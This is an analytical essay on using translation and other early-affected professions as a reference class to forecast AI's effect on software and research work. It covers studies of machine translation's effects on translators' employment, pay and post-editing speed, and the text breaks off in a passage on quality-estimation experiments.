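# Translation, transcription, illustration and customer support as guides to AI's effect on software and research work

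## Forecasting one profession from another

Translators, transcribers, illustrators and customer support agents faced capable artificial intelligence (AI) before most other office workers. Google adopted the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, for machine translation in 2017, so translators had been competing with such software for about five years when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Transcribers faced similar competition from speech recognition, illustrators from image generators, and customer support agents from chatbots. Software developers were affected later. By 2026 many experienced developers wrote little or no code by hand and instead directed AI agents that wrote it, and AI had begun to take over parts of research as well.

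If AI reached translation, transcription, illustration and customer support first, the history of these four early professions might be used to forecast AI's effect on two target professions, software development and research.

People who have tried to forecast one profession from another have reached different conclusions. The journalist Timothy B. Lee concluded in Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* (2023) that automation is gradual and that job losses elsewhere would probably take decades. The researchers Dandan Qiao, Huaxia Rui and Qian Xiong hold that AI first helps and later hurts workers in every occupation, but that the shift comes at different times. Sarah O'Connor and John Burn-Murdoch argue in the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) that the outcome depends on which part of the job AI takes. Marco Trombetti,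 who runs the translation company Translated, treats progress in translation as a measure of progress in AI generally.

### Reference classes

The best-known story in the literature on forecasting one case from similar ones is told in Daniel Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s, Kahneman, a psychologist, assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how comparable teams had fared from the same point. Fox, who had just guessed about two years, said that about 40 per cent had never finished and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. The team carried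 on anyway, the book took eight years, and nobody used it.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's way of guessing the inside view, in which the forecaster reasons from the plan at hand. The outside view starts from what happened in a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to forecast from. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blamed overly optimistic forecasts on the inside view and on a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique. A developer who lists the ways in which software differs from translation is taking the inside view. The list may well be correct, but Kahneman's team presumably also had correct reasons for expecting to finish in two years, and its forecast was still wrong.

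Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) describes three steps: find a class of similar past projects, establish how their outcomes were distributed, and place the new project in that distribution. For British road schemes he used 172 completed projects, of which 80 per cent had overrun their budgets by 32 per cent or less. Managers with a £100 million estimate who accept a one-in-five risk of overrun should therefore budget £132 million. They may add less only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than was done for the earlier projects.

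The four early professions fall well short of a proper reference class. Four cases are too few to form a distribution, and all four professions are still changing, whereas Flyvbjerg's roads were finished. Nor are the cases independent, since the same few advances in neural networks reached all of them within a decade or so. Flyvbjerg also concedes that choosing a class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes without precedent. The professions can still be used in the looser method that Kahneman recommends, which takes the class as a baseline and then adjusts for what is known about the case. He calls the accuracy of Fox's figures "surely a fluke" and claims only that a properly chosen class puts the forecaster in roughly the right region.

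Choosing the right reference class is difficult. In Flyvbjerg's categories, a guided bus on wheels counts as a road scheme and a guided bus on tracks counts as rail. For the same one-in-five risk of overrun, the uplift is 32 per cent for road and 57 per cent for rail, so a £100 million estimate becomes £132 million or £157 million depending on the category.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and the probability one assigns to it can change with the class one picks. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that versions of the problem affect all the main theories of probability, including the one that treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. Most people regard it as a difficulty only for frequentists, who define probability as a frequency in a series of cases. If Hájek is right, forecasters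 still face the problem when they call their number a hunch. According to Roth and Tolbert's *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once. Those tools cannot solve it for an individual case such as the future of software development.

Software developers and translators belong to the same reference class if occupations are grouped by output, since both deliver text. They belong to different classes if occupations are grouped by whether an easy test can show that a machine's draft works, because a developer can run a program but a translator has no equivalent test for a contract. A third class contains occupations that grew after adopting labour-saving tools, as programming did after compilers began to generate machine instructions. Lee, Qiao and the others disagree largely about which class to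 use. Qiao, Rui and Xiong put every occupation in one class, whereas O'Connor and Burn-Murdoch would sort occupations by the kind of task that AI removes. Flyvbjerg could defend his categories with statistical tests on completed projects, but four professions are too few for such tests, so the case for grouping them with software has to rest on an argument about causes.

### Leading indicators

A reference class gives a range of outcomes and, at best, rough durations. Forecasters who want to know when something will turn look for a leading indicator, a measure that turns before it does. The OECD has published such indicators for the business cycle since the 1970s, and *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators* (Gyomai and Guidetti, 2012) explains how it selects them. An indicator must turn six to nine months ahead on average, and the lead should not vary much from one turning point to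 the next. It should neither miss cycles nor flag extra ones. There must also be an economic reason for the lead. New orders qualify because factories receive orders before they fill them.

Indicators with long records still fail. Fortune (2024) quoted Ryan Boyle, of the bank Northern Trust, as saying that economists' recession signals had "really failed us during the past two years." His examples included two consecutive quarters of shrinking output, which is the textbook definition of a recession, and the inverted yield curve, in which long-term interest rates fall below short-term ones. US output shrank for two consecutive quarters in early 2022, but employment, industrial production and spending did not fit a recession. The economists who date US recessions declined to declare one, and statisticians later revised one of the two quarters to growth.

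The idea can apply to professions in two ways. The first is within a single profession, where one measure may turn before another. In Burn-Murdoch's US figures in the Financial Times, translators' pay relative to the economy-wide average peaked around 2010, as Google Translate took off. The number of translators then grew only slowly, and fell markedly only in the 2020s. Pay therefore seems to have led employment by about ten years, plausibly because clients can use mediocre machine translation to bargain down the price long before they can do without the translator. But this is one turning point in one occupation, which isn't enough to judge whether the lead is consistent.

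The claim would be that a change in translation work is followed by a similar change in software work. This depends mainly on the two changes having the same cause. If companies hire fewer developers because interest rates have risen, or because they hired too many in a boom, then the resemblance to translation is a coincidence, and what later happened to translators is no guide to what developers should expect.

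### Four stages

Many accounts of the early professions can be fitted to one sequence, the four-stage pattern, in which the worker's part shrinks step by step.

At the tool stage, AI does side tasks on request and the worker produces the work. For example, a translator asks a chatbot how lawyers usually render a term, then writes the sentence herself. Much early chatbot use was like this. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in 2024. In 40 per cent of them, the work activities the user was pursuing did not overlap at all with those the AI performed. A profession has entered this stage when its members report using AI regularly but their contracts and rates have not changed.

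The aid stage begins when the machine suggests parts of the work while the worker still writes or makes it. For example, a code editor is an aid when it proposes the rest of a line for the developer to accept or overwrite. A sign of this stage is that employers start licensing the software for whole teams, and it is built into the programs the profession already uses.

In post-editing, the machine produces a full draft, and the worker checks and corrects it. Subtitling agencies adopted this approach, and O'Connor interviewed Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, for the Financial Times. One big agency used to offer $5 per minute of video and cut that to $1.50 when it moved to machine drafts. Someone on the new rate has to work about 3.3 times as fast to earn the same per hour. A separate, lower rate for checking marks the post-editor stage and is easy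 to observe, since agencies have to tell people what they pay.

At the residual specialist stage, ordinary work is delivered without human involvement, and people handle only the cases where errors are costly or someone requires a human. Barbara Leon, a freelancer in Spain whom Lee interviewed for Understanding AI, translates contracts, divorce agreements and immigration records. She says there are 20 or 30 ways to put the legal concept of a "trust" into Spanish, and some of her documents go to courts or agencies that require sign-off from a human expert. Work like hers existed before machine translation, so its survival alone is weak evidence that translation has reached this stage. A better sign is that clients stop paying for human review of everything else. O'Connor hears that more companies are doing so because they are increasingly satisfied with the raw machine output.

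These stages don't have to happen in order, or to a whole profession at once. Lee found that translation is a collection of separate markets that require different skills, so court documents and bike-fork manuals can be at different stages at the same time.

### Why these professions came first

The four professions were easy for AI to affect partly because their ordinary work produces the data that developers need to train a model. Translators produce pairs of source text and translation, which pass through agencies and platforms to the companies that build the models. Transcribers pair recordings with text, captions describe pictures on the web, and support centres keep logs of questions and answers.

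Translation, transcription, illustration and customer support produce text, sound or images, which a model can produce in full. Tomlinson and colleagues found that people used Copilot most often, and most successfully, to create, gather and pass on information.

Work in the early professions also comes in small, separable pieces. A client can hand over a page, an hour of audio or one customer's question without explaining the rest of the business. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and employment, rates tasks by how much knowledge they require, how clear the goal is, how far they depend on other tasks, and how much context they need. Much of the early professions' work is simple on most of these measures. The tasks in over 70 per cent of the experiments the review covers are simple in the same way, so there is least experimental evidence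 on the kind of work that researchers and senior developers do.

Freelancing then made the effect quick and visible, because a client can stop ordering from a freelancer without dismissing anyone. New translation projects advertised on the big online marketplaces fell by almost 50 per cent in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, according to figures Burn-Murdoch cites. Customer support fits this pattern least well, since most agents are employees of the company or of a contractor.

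Translation, transcription, illustration and customer support are a biased reference class. AI affected them early partly because they were easy to automate, so forecasts based on them will tend to overstate its effect on harder professions. But the professions AI reaches later will face much stronger AI, so those forecasts could also understate the effect. We cannot tell from these four cases alone which of the two matters more.

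### Tasks, prices and comparison groups

A task is a single piece of work, such as proofreading a contract. A job is the set of tasks one person does for a living, and an occupation is all the jobs of one kind. The O*NET database, which the US Department of Labor sponsors, divides about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. AI takes over tasks, and whether jobs disappear as a result depends on what other tasks they include and how much more customers buy.

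Economists distinguish AI's displacement effect, the fall in demand for workers when clients use AI instead, from its productivity effect, the gain to workers when AI lets them do more at lower cost. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues contrast self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, with autopilots, which make pilots more valuable. Both effects can act on the same occupation at once, and the balance depends heavily on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent.

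Arle Lommel, an analyst at the market research firm CSA, told Lee that a machine draft with a human check cost about 60 per cent as much as a conventional translation, and that many clients used the saving to have more text translated. At that price, clients must buy two-thirds more text to spend as much as before. If the price elasticity of demand is a constant ε, the quantity bought is multiplied by 0.6 to the power −ε, and total spending by 0.6 to the power 1 − ε. If ε is 0.5, clients buy 29 per cent more text and spend 23 per cent less. If ε is 1, their spending does not change. If ε is 1.5, they buy a little over twice as much text and spend 29 per cent more. Translators' hours can fall even when the number of words doubles, if the time spent on each word falls by more than half.

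Researchers often separate the effect of AI from other influences on a labour market with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Suppose that translation postings on a freelance site fall from 100 a day to 70 after a new model comes out, while postings for work that AI cannot do fall from 100 to 90. The estimated effect is −30 minus −10, or a loss of 20 postings a day. This estimate is reliable only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new model. The method also needs a comparison group that AI has not affected. Tomlinson and colleagues found that most occupations include at least some of the information work for which people already use AI, so such groups are getting harder to find.

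## Translation: from writing the text to correcting the machine's

Translation has the longest record of the four early professions. Agencies went through the stages roughly in order, from software that looked things up, to machine drafts that translators corrected, to texts that no translator sees. But clients seem to have stopped ordering some translations several years before agencies commonly asked translators to correct machine drafts, so a forecaster who watched only how translators worked would have missed the first losses of work.

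### From 1954 to large language models

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies the future of work at Oxford, dates the first significant attempt at automatic translation to an experiment on IBM's 701 computer in 1954. Cold War governments wanted Russian scientific papers in English. In 1966 the ALPAC report, an influential American study, questioned whether machine translation was feasible, and research funding shrank.

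In the 1990s, translators instead took up translation memory, a database of sentences that people have already translated. When a new sentence resembles an old one, the software offers the old translation, and the translator accepts or rewrites it. This aid stage, when software could only reuse translations people had written, lasted about twenty years.

The public, meanwhile, got machine translation for free. Babel Fish appeared on the web in 1997 and Google Translate in 2006. Google's first system was statistical, which means it used huge collections of texts in two languages to estimate the most likely translation. In 2010 Google released a phone app for Translate, and its Chrome browser began offering to translate web pages.

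Google replaced its statistical translation system with a neural network in 2016, and the output became much more fluent. Agencies took up machine translation post-editing around the same year, according to *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life Survey Report 2025* (Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues, 2025). In late 2022, ChatGPT gave clients a large language model that could translate and also follow instructions about tone and terminology.

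Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, according to Google figures reported in Colliander's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (2026). That is at most a thousand words per user a month, and most of them would never have gone to a translator at any price. Machines produce most of the world's translated words, but an estimate Colliander cites puts direct sales of machine translation, outside general AI subscriptions, at $1.4 billion in 2025. Sakamoto and colleagues put the whole language industry at $31.7 billion that year.

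### How an agency job runs

Freelancers get most of their work through agencies, which find the clients, assign the texts and set the rates. In the British survey by Sakamoto and colleagues, direct clients supplied only 36 per cent of the average translator's work. One imaginary job can serve as an example, a 10,000-word product manual for which the agency pays 10 cents a word.

The translator writes all 10,000 words with only dictionaries and glossaries to help, and earns $1,000. A second linguist often checks the translation against the original.

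With translation memory, the agency first compares the manual with last year's edition. Suppose 3,000 words are the same. The translator translates the other 7,000 and checks that the old sentences still fit. If the agency deducts all the repeated words, she earns $700 at the same rate per word. Agencies in China began to introduce such deductions in 2024, according to *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), a report on four translators by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

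In post-editing, the agency runs the manual through a translation engine before anyone reads it. The translator then corrects the draft against the original at a lower rate per word, though the size of the discount varies widely. When the agency GTS Translation surveyed translators, those who gave a discount most commonly gave 10 to 30 per cent, and some gave 50. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts told O'Connor of the Financial Times that agencies in her field had cut rates by about half, and the subtitling agency described earlier cut its rate by 70 per cent. At these discounts, the translator would earn between $300 and $900 for the manual. Whether that is a good deal depends on the time to edit, which is the number of seconds it takes to check and correct each word. If the draft is poor, the translator usually does the extra work unpaid, because the agency has already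 fixed the rate.

With large language models, the client may never send the manual to an agency. Buyers in China now combine their own staff, AI tools and outsourcing as needed, according to *更智能更专业 翻译行业迎“智变”*, an article on the Chinese news site 环球网 about the national industry report for 2026. An employee might translate the manual with a chatbot, read it over, and send out perhaps only the safety warnings, leaving the translator a few hundred words or nothing.

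虎嗅网 reports that high-end written translation in China paid 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters in 2017. By 2026, ordinary work commonly paid 150 to 200 yuan, and offers of 30 or 40 yuan were easy to find at the bottom of the market. Comparing these figures exaggerates the fall in prices, because the 2017 figure is for the best-paid work. The individual cuts are easier to trust. From 2024, agencies lowered their rates by 5 to 15 yuan per thousand characters at a time as they moved to machine drafts.

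### Google Translate and the missing jobs

The best-known attempt to measure machine translation's effect on employment is by Llanos-Paredes and Frey, who compared 695 local labour markets across the United States after Google released its Translate app in 2010. Use of Google Translate varied widely between places. They estimated it from regional search interest and compared it with the number of translators and interpreters working in each place. Translator employment did worse where adoption was higher.

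A correlation of this kind could easily mislead. A city with a growing immigrant population might search for Google Translate more often and also hire more interpreters, which would hide any damage. A city with a declining export industry might lose translators for reasons unrelated to software. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that raises or lowers adoption in a place but should have no other connection with translators' jobs, and estimated the effect from only the part of adoption that it explains. They also ran placebo tests, which repeat the analysis where no effect should appear. The negative relationship held up in both. However, the instrument is valid only if it affects jobs solely through adoption, and no statistical test can fully confirm that.

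Frey estimates that about 28,000 more jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. That is equal to more than a third of the 73,900 jobs the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in the whole US occupation in 2025. Few of these jobs were lost through layoffs. Michigan Public (2024) reported from the bureau's figures that the number of US translators and interpreters grew by 49.4 per cent between 2008 and 2018, largely because of globalisation. If Llanos-Paredes and Frey are right, it would have grown even faster without machine translation.

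The two researchers also looked at millions of job advertisements for other occupations. Where people used machine translation heavily, employers asked less often for skills in Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. The drop was smaller in IT and engineering.

Gabriel Fairman, who founded the translation software company wxrks, thinks searches for Google Translate are the wrong measure. *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, by Correa Gomes on the wxrks site, presents his argument that ordinary people use Google Translate to read web pages, while the companies that buy most translation go through vendors and long contracts. He says their procurement departments don't search for Google Translate before cutting the translation budget. He adds that agencies rarely advertise for translators because they already have their freelancers, and that the missing American jobs may exist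 in Brazil or Vietnam.

Fairman is right about what searches measure, but a poor measure does not by itself produce a negative result. If local searches were unrelated to translators' work, the number of translators would have changed at the same rate in places with many searches as elsewhere, and the estimate would have been close to zero. For his point to explain the finding, something else must both raise searches in a place and reduce the number of translators there. That is possible, but the instrument and the placebo tests are meant to rule it out. His remark about advertising doesn't affect the employment result, which comes from data on working translators.

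The objection is more serious for the figure of 28,000. Turning local comparisons into a national total requires assuming that a job missing in Houston did not appear in Denver or Hanoi instead. Companies also buy translation from other regions, so when one in Ohio switches to machine drafts, the translator who loses the work may live in Florida. And if large companies everywhere had switched at the same time, a comparison between places would have missed the resulting losses completely, so the true loss could be larger than 28,000 as well as smaller. The evidence supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but the total is a rough guess.

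Direct evidence on employers is mixed. An OECD working paper, *Not lost in translation*, tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019, when neural translation arrived. Lightcast, which supplied the data, reports in *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* that the number of vacancies changed little. Vacancies grew notably in the United States and Canada between 2018 and 2019 and fell considerably in the United Kingdom between 2016 and 2017. This helps Fairman's case a little, since employers kept looking for staff as the software improved. But by his own account agencies seldom advertise for freelancers, so vacancy data can't show what happened to most of them.

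### Neural translation on a freelance platform

Online freelance marketplaces avoid two of these problems. They record transactions rather than searches, and they have buyers and sellers all over the world, so work moving from America to Vietnam cannot alone explain a fall in the total.

Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal (2024), in *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, used Google's switch to neural translation in 2016 and 2017 as a natural experiment on one such marketplace, applying difference-in-differences. An earlier seminar abstract that appears to describe the same research, *Does AI Replace Labor (yet) ?*, reports a considerable drop in transactions for the languages that Google's new system could translate. The later paper finds the drop both in the market as a whole and for individual translators. The market total therefore did not fall only because people left the platform, since translators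 who stayed also sold less.

Yilmaz and colleagues found that Google's 2016 system reduced orders for texts with analytical content more than for texts with cultural or emotional content. The system translated the second kind badly, and the next systems did better. O'Connor found agencies sending out even television subtitles, which are full of jokes and idiom, as machine drafts for correction. A forecast in 2017 that creative translation was safe would have been reasonable, but forecasts based on what a machine currently does badly can go out of date in a few years. Software developers who make such forecasts about their own work have the same problem.

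Freelance marketplaces are not typical of the whole industry, because their buyers tend to be small, their jobs short, and their contracts easy to end. A large company with a five-year agency contract would have reacted later, probably by asking for a lower price.

### Translators and their work since ChatGPT

US statistics count translators and interpreters together, so growth in interpreting can hide a decline in written translation. Schools, hospitals and government employ 27 per cent of the combined group, and much of the work there is interpreting for parents, patients and defendants. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects more demand for American Sign Language interpreters because of video relay calls.

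Even so, Burn-Murdoch finds that the group's combined share of US employment is now almost 20 per cent below its peak. The slow growth in his data after 2010 is hard to reconcile with the 49.4 per cent growth that Michigan Public reports for 2008 to 2018. His series leaves out freelancers, which may account for some of the gap. The government also changed its method after 2018, so nobody can simply extend the older series to the present.

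Pay has slipped too, though how far depends on the comparison. Burn-Murdoch reports that typical translators' wages are now consistently below the economy-wide average for the first time. By the bureau's figures, the median interpreter or translator earned $60,170 in May 2025, well above the $50,980 median for all occupations. Both can be true because a few very high earners pull the economy-wide average far above the median. Neither figure covers the self-employed, who hold 28 per cent of the jobs and are probably doing worse.

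The main evidence on freelancers is that online translation projects nearly halved after ChatGPT's launch, according to the Online Labour Index, which the Oxford Internet Institute built to track advertised gig work. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, so a wider slump in online freelancing may explain some of the fall. Qiao, Rui and Xiong compare translation with other kinds of freelance work, which gives better evidence of ChatGPT's own effect.

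China publishes the most detailed figures on how translation is now done. 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, reports a talk by Peng Tianyang, head of the graduate school of translation at Beijing International Studies University, who quoted the 2026 report on the Chinese industry. Firms deliver nearly 30 per cent of translation tasks by machine alone and about 40 per cent by machine with a human editor, which leaves about a third for translators to write from scratch. If these shares are right, people are correcting a machine in more than half of the tasks they still work on. These are shares of tasks, not of words or money, and the tasks left to people may well be larger and better paid.

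According to 环球网, the industry's output was 70.12 billion yuan in 2025. Peng said this was a decline, but told his audience not to be too pessimistic because the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. That is a reasonable defence of the industry but little comfort to translators, because those companies' revenue is not income for translators. The report also puts the number of people working in translation at 6.87 million, 0.9 per cent more than a year before. Output per person is therefore about 10,000 yuan a year, too little to live on in a Chinese city. Most of these people must translate occasionally or on the side, so the growth in their number is almost no guide to whether translation still supports a career.

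Large suppliers have kept growing, partly by selling things other than traditional language services. TransPerfect, one of the biggest translation companies, took in $1.32 billion in 2025, 7 per cent more than the year before, according to golingo's *TransPerfect 公司 2025 年收入增长 7%,语言服务收入占比降至 50% 以下* (2026). Traditional language services made up less than half of that total for the first time. Corporate customers are still spending, as Fairman would expect, but we can't tell from the company's revenue how much of the money reaches translators.

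### What translators say about it

Sakamoto and colleagues surveyed members of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting in August and September 2024 and analysed 381 replies. Post-editing made up 23.5 per cent of the average respondent's work. A third did none, and for 18 per cent it was more than half of their work. Eight years after neural translation arrived, most of these translators were still mainly writing their own text. They are a favoured group. Their average age is 54, they have about 20 years in the profession, and many can turn down work they dislike. Most translators who had already given up would no longer be members, so the survey probably understates the damage.

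Just over a quarter thought they earned a fair rate for their experience, and about half thought they did not. Asked whether they enjoyed post-editing, they averaged 2.36 on a scale where 3 is neutral. Yet they scored 3.58 for overall quality of working life, slightly above the 3.43 UK academics scored in 2019. They liked working from home and choosing their clients, but they scored well below the academics on control over their work.

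The more post-editing respondents did, the less fair they thought their pay and the worse they thought the job fitted their skills. Post-editing probably makes translators unhappy, but the correlation may also arise because translators with few direct clients and little bargaining power are the ones who have to accept it. Respondents with more direct clients were happier with their pay and less willing to post-edit.

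For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) put similar questions to members of Quebec's professional association in November and December 2025. Respondents generally reported that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing, and many had lost work to AI. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4 per cent were thinking of it and 17.8 per cent were undecided. In Britain a year earlier, 66 per cent had said they would stay for at least five years. The Quebec answers look worse, but the questions differed, and Quebec's translators work mostly from English into French, which AI handles well. They also have reason to worry because Canada's federal Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, plans to cut a quarter of its staff by 2030.

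Pessimism in surveys is weak evidence of decline by itself. Sakamoto and colleagues note that translators felt much the same when translation memory spread in the 1990s and when post-editing spread in the 2010s. In the United States, the profession kept growing for years after the 1990s scare. This time, translators are complaining about the volume of work as well as the price. Of the 212 people who answered the British survey's open question, 78 said they did not have enough work.

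### Who still translates, and why

People keep the work when a rule requires a person, a client wants someone to answer for mistakes, or the machine is not good enough. Some of these protections are more durable than others.

Legal requirements protect a small part of the profession well. Most US states require court interpreters to hold a certificate, and federal courts certify interpreters in Spanish, Navajo and Haitian Creole. Some courts and agencies require an expert's sign-off on translated documents, as with Barbara Leon's. These rules will stay in place, however good the models get, until a legislature or a court changes them. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that translators and interpreters do not generally need certification, so most of them have no such protection.

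In medical and confidential work, the main reason to use a human translator is liability. A patient who signs a badly translated consent form may sue, and the hospital wants somebody responsible for the text. Better machines can strengthen this motive for a while. Colliander reports experts' warnings that errors become harder to spot as the text sounds more natural, and a client who cannot read the target language cannot check for them. In a Finnish article, *Mihin kääntäjiä ja tulkkeja enää tarvitaan tekoälyn aikakaudella?*, public bodies and professional associations defend human translators on similar grounds, citing citizens' rights, data security and access to interpreting in emergencies. Many of them have an interest in that conclusion, and the data security argument weakens once a hospital can run a good model on its own computers.

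All three protect legal translation, which is probably why it is so often the example of work that will last. Leon has to know the legal systems on both sides of the Atlantic as well as the two languages. The chemistry blogger Chemjobber (2023) describes a similar but more modest case. Google's translation of a Chinese patent got him most of the way, but he found the one detail he needed only by looking up the text character by character.

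Literary translation depends almost entirely on quality and reputation. Peng told his audience that no reputable publisher would print a raw machine translation. He may be right, but publishers could still print a corrected one, and the translator would then be a post-editor like everyone else. Peng also pointed out that the copyright in a translation made jointly by AI and a person is unsettled. For now this gives publishers a legal reason to want a human author, but one court ruling could remove it.

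Live interpreting has held up better than written translation, though not everywhere. 虎嗅网 reports that cheap AI captions have replaced interpreters at small and medium-sized events in China and that interpreting orders overall have fallen by at least 20 per cent. Anna, who runs one of the companies in the report, moved into medical work, where clients pay for confidentiality and for someone who can handle the unexpected. She charged 3,500 yuan for a day's interpreting in 2017 and now gets up to 8,000 from direct clients. Even so, her company earns 600,000 to 700,000 yuan a year, slightly less than before the pandemic.

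## When checking a machine draft is cheaper than doing the work

For most written translation, agencies and clients must now decide how much human attention a machine's draft needs. Agencies compare the time a translator takes to check and correct the draft with the time she would take to translate the text from scratch. Clients compare the price of a check with the losses it prevents.

### Two thresholds

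A machine draft saves a translator time if checking and fixing it takes less time than translating from scratch. This is the post-editing threshold. Suppose she writes 600 words an hour, or one every six seconds. If she needs 1.5 seconds a word to compare the draft with the original and 2 seconds a word to correct it, a 1,000-word text takes her 58 minutes instead of 100. If the draft is worse and the corrections take 5 seconds a word, she needs 108 minutes and would have done better to ignore it. She has to read the draft to find out how bad it is, so she spends the checking time whether or not she uses it.

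The client decides whether a check is worth buying. A reviewer who reads one word a second takes about 17 minutes to read 1,000 words, which costs $10 at $36 an hour. A client who considers the cost won't buy the check if it prevents less than $10 of expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a harmful error that the reviewer would have caught, multiplied by the damage it would do. That comes to $5 for a shelf-assembly leaflet with a one in 1,000 chance of a $5,000 mistake, but $1,000 for a surgical consent form with the same chance of a $1 million lawsuit.

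Better machines push work across both thresholds, but in different ways. Correction time can fall almost to zero, but checking always takes at least as long as reading the text. The loss that checking prevents also falls toward zero as errors become rarer, so checking eventually stops being worthwhile, except where a single error is very expensive.

The cost of removing each error can rise quickly as errors become rarer, as figures from Trombetti's company, Translated, show. Its *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* put raw machine output at about 50 errors per 1,000 words, falling to 10 after one professional review and to 5 after a second. If the first reviewer takes two seconds a word, the review costs $20 per 1,000 words, or 50 cents for each of the 40 errors removed. A second review at one second a word costs $10, or $2 for each of the five errors removed.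 Translated's *The Power of Languages* announced the company's language model Lara and gave its error rate as 2.4 per 1,000 words. If a $10 review caught half of those errors, each would cost more than $8 to remove. The company may have counted errors differently in the two cases, so the $8 is only an illustration.

Translated's advice to its customers follows the same logic. Translated's *Lara 3 Overview* (2026) requires human review for legal and regulated texts, while Translated's *Evaluating AI Translation Quality* calls AI alone often sufficient for internal communications. The software is the same in both cases, and only the consequences of a mistake differ. But clients count only their own losses. If a mistranslated allergy warning harms a tourist who never complains, the restaurant has no financial reason to pay for a check.

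### How much faster post-editing is

The largest study of translators' working speed is Silvia Terribile's *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (2023). Terribile, a researcher at the University of Manchester, analysed 90 million words that 879 freelancers had translated or post-edited for one agency, TranslateMedia, between January 2019 and June 2021. The data covered 11 language pairs, ten of them from English. The agency's software timed the work and left out pauses longer than two minutes.

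Post-editors worked 66 per cent faster on average than people translating from scratch. At that speed, a translator would earn the same per hour if the agency cut her rate by 40 per cent. O'Connor heard about cuts of roughly 50 per cent, which would leave the translator earning less.

The gains varied widely between languages. Post-editing was 130 per cent faster from English into French and 7 per cent slower from English into Swedish. For Polish, the apparent average gain of 18 per cent came from the fastest 11 per cent of jobs. One of them had a recorded speed of 9,721 words an hour, which is about as fast as anyone could read the original and the translation without editing anything. In the other 89 per cent of jobs, post-editors managed 520 words an hour, compared with 544 for translators working from scratch once Terribile had removed their outliers too.

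Individual jobs varied just as much. The middle half of the post-editing jobs ran at 530 to 1,440 words an hour and the middle half of the ordinary translation jobs at 330 to 820, so many ordinary jobs went faster than many post-editing jobs.

These figures probably overstate what post-editing would save on a text picked at random. TranslateMedia's managers chose which jobs to post-edit case by case, based partly on the quality of machine translation, and they tended to pick well-structured, repetitive texts, which are also quicker to translate by hand. However, the data predate ChatGPT. *Extending CREAMT* (2025), an experiment with professional literary translators, found that editing a large language model's draft took significantly less time than translating from scratch and produced similarly creative translations.

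Agencies use post-editing even where it saves translators no time. TranslateMedia's freelancers post-edited more than a million words of Swedish. An agency that pays by the word can save money even when post-editing takes the translator longer, so the spread of the practice is weak evidence that a profession has crossed the post-editing threshold.

Terribile also compared speed with edit distance, the share of characters the translator changed. Translators who changed more of the machine's text tended to work more slowly, but the correlation was moderate, and weak once she included sentences from translation memory. Some agencies base pay on edit distance. In a summary for Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists, Terribile asks them to stop, partly because translators could earn more by making needless changes.

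Much of the work evidently goes into reading and deciding. Vadehra et al. (2025) found something similar in *Time Is Effort* when they timed people correcting English grammar. Judging whether a sentence needed any correction was among the things that affected the time most. Editors still have to make that judgment when the draft is better, and they may spend a long time on a sentence without changing it.

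### Errors that read well

Older translation engines often produced clumsy or ungrammatical sentences, which a reviewer could spot from the translation alone. A large language model's mistakes tend to be well-formed sentences with the wrong meaning. To find them, a reviewer has to compare each sentence with the original and know the subject well enough to notice a wrong term. Translated's *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* calls this the "fluency trap".

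The company's overview of Lara 3 gives an example from a client's stored translations. The English sentence was "Do not share your password with others," but the stored French translation was a polite request for readers to share their password with their team. The French is grammatically correct, and nobody reading it without the English would question it.

Fluent errors increase the review time needed to catch each mistake, since the reviewer must either read more slowly or miss more. The review threshold implies that this can lead a client to drop the check just as the remaining errors become harder to spot. Reviewers may also take less care when a text reads well. At TranslateMedia a second linguist revised every text, to the same standard and for the same pay whether or not a machine had drafted it, yet revisers worked through post-edited texts 38 per cent faster. Terribile suggests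 that these texts may have been better, or that revisers may have taken less care over work they regarded as inferior, but her data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Directing the check, or replacing it

If reading takes most of the effort, software could in principle reduce it by detecting likely errors, which researchers call quality estimation, and highlighting them for the editor. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 42 professional translators. Twenty-four of them corrected machine translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts from English into Italian or Dutch, and the others prepared the material or graded the results. Some editors saw no highlights. Others saw highlights based on a model trained to find errors, on the translation model's own uncertainty, or on places where at least two of three other translators had made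 a change.

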